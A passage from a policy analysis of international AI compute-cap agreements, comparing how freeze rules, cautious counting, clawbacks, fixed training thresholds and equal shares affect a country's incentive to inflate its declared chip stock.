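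The parties could base their shares on stocks at the past date and the total on today's stocks. B would receive 30 per cent of 10 million, which is what it has, and nobody would have to switch off any chips. If B rushed to buy another chip before the count, the total would rise by one but B's allowance by only 0.3. A would gain 0.6 for each extra chip it bought and C would gain 0.1, so this rule restrains the largest party least. B could still falsify its figures for both dates.

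If countries declared their hardware before anyone proposed a cap, it would help to establish their past figures. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with limited declarations of their hardware and later exchange confidential yearly reports on their data centres. A party that had reported 1.9 million chips when nothing depended on the figure would find it hard to claim 2.3 million afterwards. But if governments expected a freeze, they would inflate the early declarations too.

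**Cautious counting.** The parties could count only chips that both sales records and inspections confirm, an approach similar to the Kyoto Protocol's adjustments. Suppose that auditors confirm 95 per cent of real chips and wrongly accept a quarter of the false ones. Honest declarations would then credit A with 5.7 million chips, B with 2.85 million and C with 0.95 million. If B also declared its 600,000 false chips, it would be credited with 3 million, its true stock, while A and C would each still lose 5 per cent. Every party could then justify some padding as making up for real chips that the auditors would fail to confirm. If the auditors also subtracted one chip for each false one they found, B would be credited with 2.55 million, less than the 2.85 million it would get by declaring honestly.

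The parties could also use a clawback to correct a baseline later if they found it was false. As with refrigerant allowances, taking back only the excess would not deter B. If they took back twice the excess, B would gain on average by overstating only if its chance of being caught was below 50 per cent.

A clawback cannot undo what B has already done with the chips. At half speed, 600,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for nine training runs of 10^27 FLOP. According to Bornstein and Bedi, the largest runs were approaching that size in early 2026. B would keep the trained models after it gave up the chips, so a clawback has to come quickly. The parties could also keep part of each allowance locked until the inspections were over.

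The table shows the allowances, in millions of H100-equivalents, that each rule would give if declarations were honest. The last column shows how much B would gain by overstating its stock by 20 per cent.

| Rule | A | B | C | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze today | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fixed world total, shared by declared stock | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Freeze in six months | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
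| Freeze at the stocks of six months ago | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Freeze today, cautious counting | 5.7 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Freeze today, clawback of twice the excess, 50% chance of being caught | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 on average |
| Fixed world total, equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold for training runs | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0 |

### Fixed thresholds and equal shares

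Under a fixed threshold, B gains nothing by overstating its chip stock, because its allowance does not depend on that stock. Overstating would only lead inspectors to look for chips that B does not have. B still has an incentive to hide chips or split them into groups too small to declare. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a single small group is of little use for forbidden training, but B might link many of them.

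The threshold does not stop the total stock from growing, so it cannot settle a dispute over which country has more computing power. It also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23 after two years, which would bring in much smaller sites, where detection is weakest. MIRI's draft would also restrict research to try to slow this fall, but many governments would find that harder to accept than a limit on chips.

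Equal shares also remove the reward for inflating baselines, as long as the parties fix the total without using their declarations. If the total were the sum of declared stocks, B's 600,000 false chips would raise every share by 200,000. A government cannot easily split into several countries to collect more shares, the way a company can register several firms. But A, the largest holder, would probably refuse to sign, because it would have to give up 2.7 million of its 6 million chips.

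This conflict would be sharper between the United States and China. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, so a freeze would leave China with 8 to 10 per cent of the two countries' total. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses. Equal shares would require the United States to give up 44 to 46 per cent of its computing power.

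At such a ratio, the United States would only have to overstate its stock by 8 to 11 per cent for the false chips to equal China's entire stock. Public data cannot rule out an error of that size, because Epoch AI could not trace the owners of 22 per cent of the world's frontier chips. China would need either access to American sales records or inspectors in American data centres before it could trust an American baseline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in a hypothetical scenario where the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and most of the monitoring falls on it.

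Some deals avoid baseline inflation by tying benefits to conduct. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would offer China a way to loosen American export controls if others could verify its assurances. China would have no baseline to inflate because it would not have to declare a stock.

If the parties do want a cap on total computing power, they could divide part of it equally and part in proportion to declared stock. Suppose that in the example they set the world total at 10 million chips and divide half of it each way. If all three declared honestly, A would get 4.7 million, B 3.2 million and C 2.2 million. B's gain from overstating its stock by 20 per cent would fall from 400,000 chips to 200,000. A would still have to give up more than a fifth of its chips, so it would have to want the agreement very much or get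 something else in return.
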